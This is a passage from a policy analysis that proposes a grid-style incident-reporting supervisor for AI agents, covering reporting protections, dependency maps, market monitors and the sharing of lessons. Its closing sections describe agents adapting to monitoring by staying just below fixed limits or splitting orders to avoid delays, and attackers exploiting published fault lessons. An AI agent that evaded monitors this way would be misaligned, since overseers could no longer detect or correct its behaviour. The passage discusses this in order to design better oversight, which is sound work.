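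Of the four protections, the programme should rely mainly on a separate receiver and a limit on using reports as evidence. Companies would report to the supervisor, which could not fine anyone, and regulators could not use a report to penalise the company that sent it. Regulators could still act on evidence from any other source, including the original logs, and companies would get no immunity. Names would be confidential, and an outside auditor would check the published totals.

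This protection would apply only to categories 0 to 2. In larger events, outsiders are likely to find out what happened whatever the company reports, and the public has a stronger claim to see someone held responsible. The protection would not cover crimes, deliberate harm or immediate danger in any category.

The best argument against this choice is that a developer may save money by releasing an agent with a known fault. Under the limit on evidence, the developer could report a near miss and keep selling the agent, knowing that the regulator could not use the report against it. The supervisor would know about the danger but could not punish anyone, which was INPO's position at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

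A time limit would address most of this. A company that reported a fault would have, say, 60 days to correct it. After that, the protection would still cover the original report but not later events with the same cause, and the supervisor would tell the regulator that the protection had lapsed. The company might then conceal the next near miss, but this is harder than on the grid because a failure between agents usually also leaves traces in someone else's logs.

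The remaining weakness is that faults inside a single company's systems leave no such traces. Gomez and colleagues note that developers are often the only ones who can see a hazard before it does harm, and have the least reason to report it. They conclude that reporting should be mandatory. That is right for categories 1 and above, where the grid also requires reports. Category 0 needs the protection most, because a duty to report near misses would be hard to enforce.

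### Where the comparison with the grid fails

Agents could have millions of operators, while NERC's registered entities number in the thousands at most. A supervisor could register only developers, marketplaces, payment companies and the largest operators. It should count all copies of the same software together, however small their users are, so that it does not overlook them as NERC long overlooked small solar farms. This would solve most of the problem, but it would not cover people who run open models on their own machines.

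**Models can be replaced within months.** The Wyoming analysis took almost seven months, and a developer might have replaced its model in that time. The conditions around an agent change too. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests and six months later faces dozens of competitors for the same bookings. Developers can keep old versions available to investigators, as Ezell and colleagues recommend. Analysts can also replay each event with the new version to see whether the fault remains, whereas grid engineers can replay events only in simulation. Lessons about a model's peculiarities should carry an expiry date, but those about how agents interact may last longer, because the template's fault would cause trouble with any model. Faster analysis and replays therefore compensate fairly well for this difference.

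Grid operators know which lines connect to which substations, but a supervisor of AI agents has no such map. The supervisor could build a partial one from joined logs, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested using logs to model how a malfunction might spread. But the forty purchasing agents never exchanged a message, so a map of messages would not have connected them. The supervisor should instead map what agents have in common, such as models, templates, data sources and suppliers. This map would also be incomplete, because operators may not know everything their agents depend on, and agents can find new tools while they are running.

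Agents have no physical signal like the grid's frequency, which immediately reveals a large loss of power. The closest substitutes are measurements at points that many agents have to pass through, such as sudden jumps in orders, cancellations or payments. These can work within one market, but each has to be designed for a particular kind of trouble. A monitor for glove orders won't detect a wave of cancelled flights, and no redesign would give the supervisor a single number that responds to every kind of trouble.

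**Competitors and attackers may also read the lessons.** Unlike a utility, which gains little from its neighbour's blackout, a developer may gain from its rival's embarrassment. An attacker could use the glove lesson to cause a shortage with one false notice. Tomašev and colleagues would let only vetted overseers see incident records. A supervisor could publish the remedy at once and share the details only with vetted engineers until most operators had made the correction. It should also combine commercial data itself, because rivals that exchanged order and price data could end up colluding. These measures help, but small operators might not get the details, and a capable attacker can often work out a fault from its remedy.

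**Agents that adapt to the monitoring.** Unlike a power line, an agent can change its behaviour in response to being monitored. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed limit, and they recommend limits that are hidden and change over time. In the glove market, agents might split a large order among several distributors to avoid a delay. This could happen without anyone intending it, because hospitals would keep the agents whose orders went through. But hidden limits create a fairness problem, because operators cannot comply with rules they cannot read. The supervisor could publish every duty that carries a penalty and hide only the triggers for a delay or an inspection.

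Even so, no design fully removes this difference. If the monitors raised fewer alarms one year, the agents might have become safer or merely better at avoiding detection. The supervisor could tell which had happened only by having people examine a random sample of complete logs, including those of agents that had never set off an alarm.
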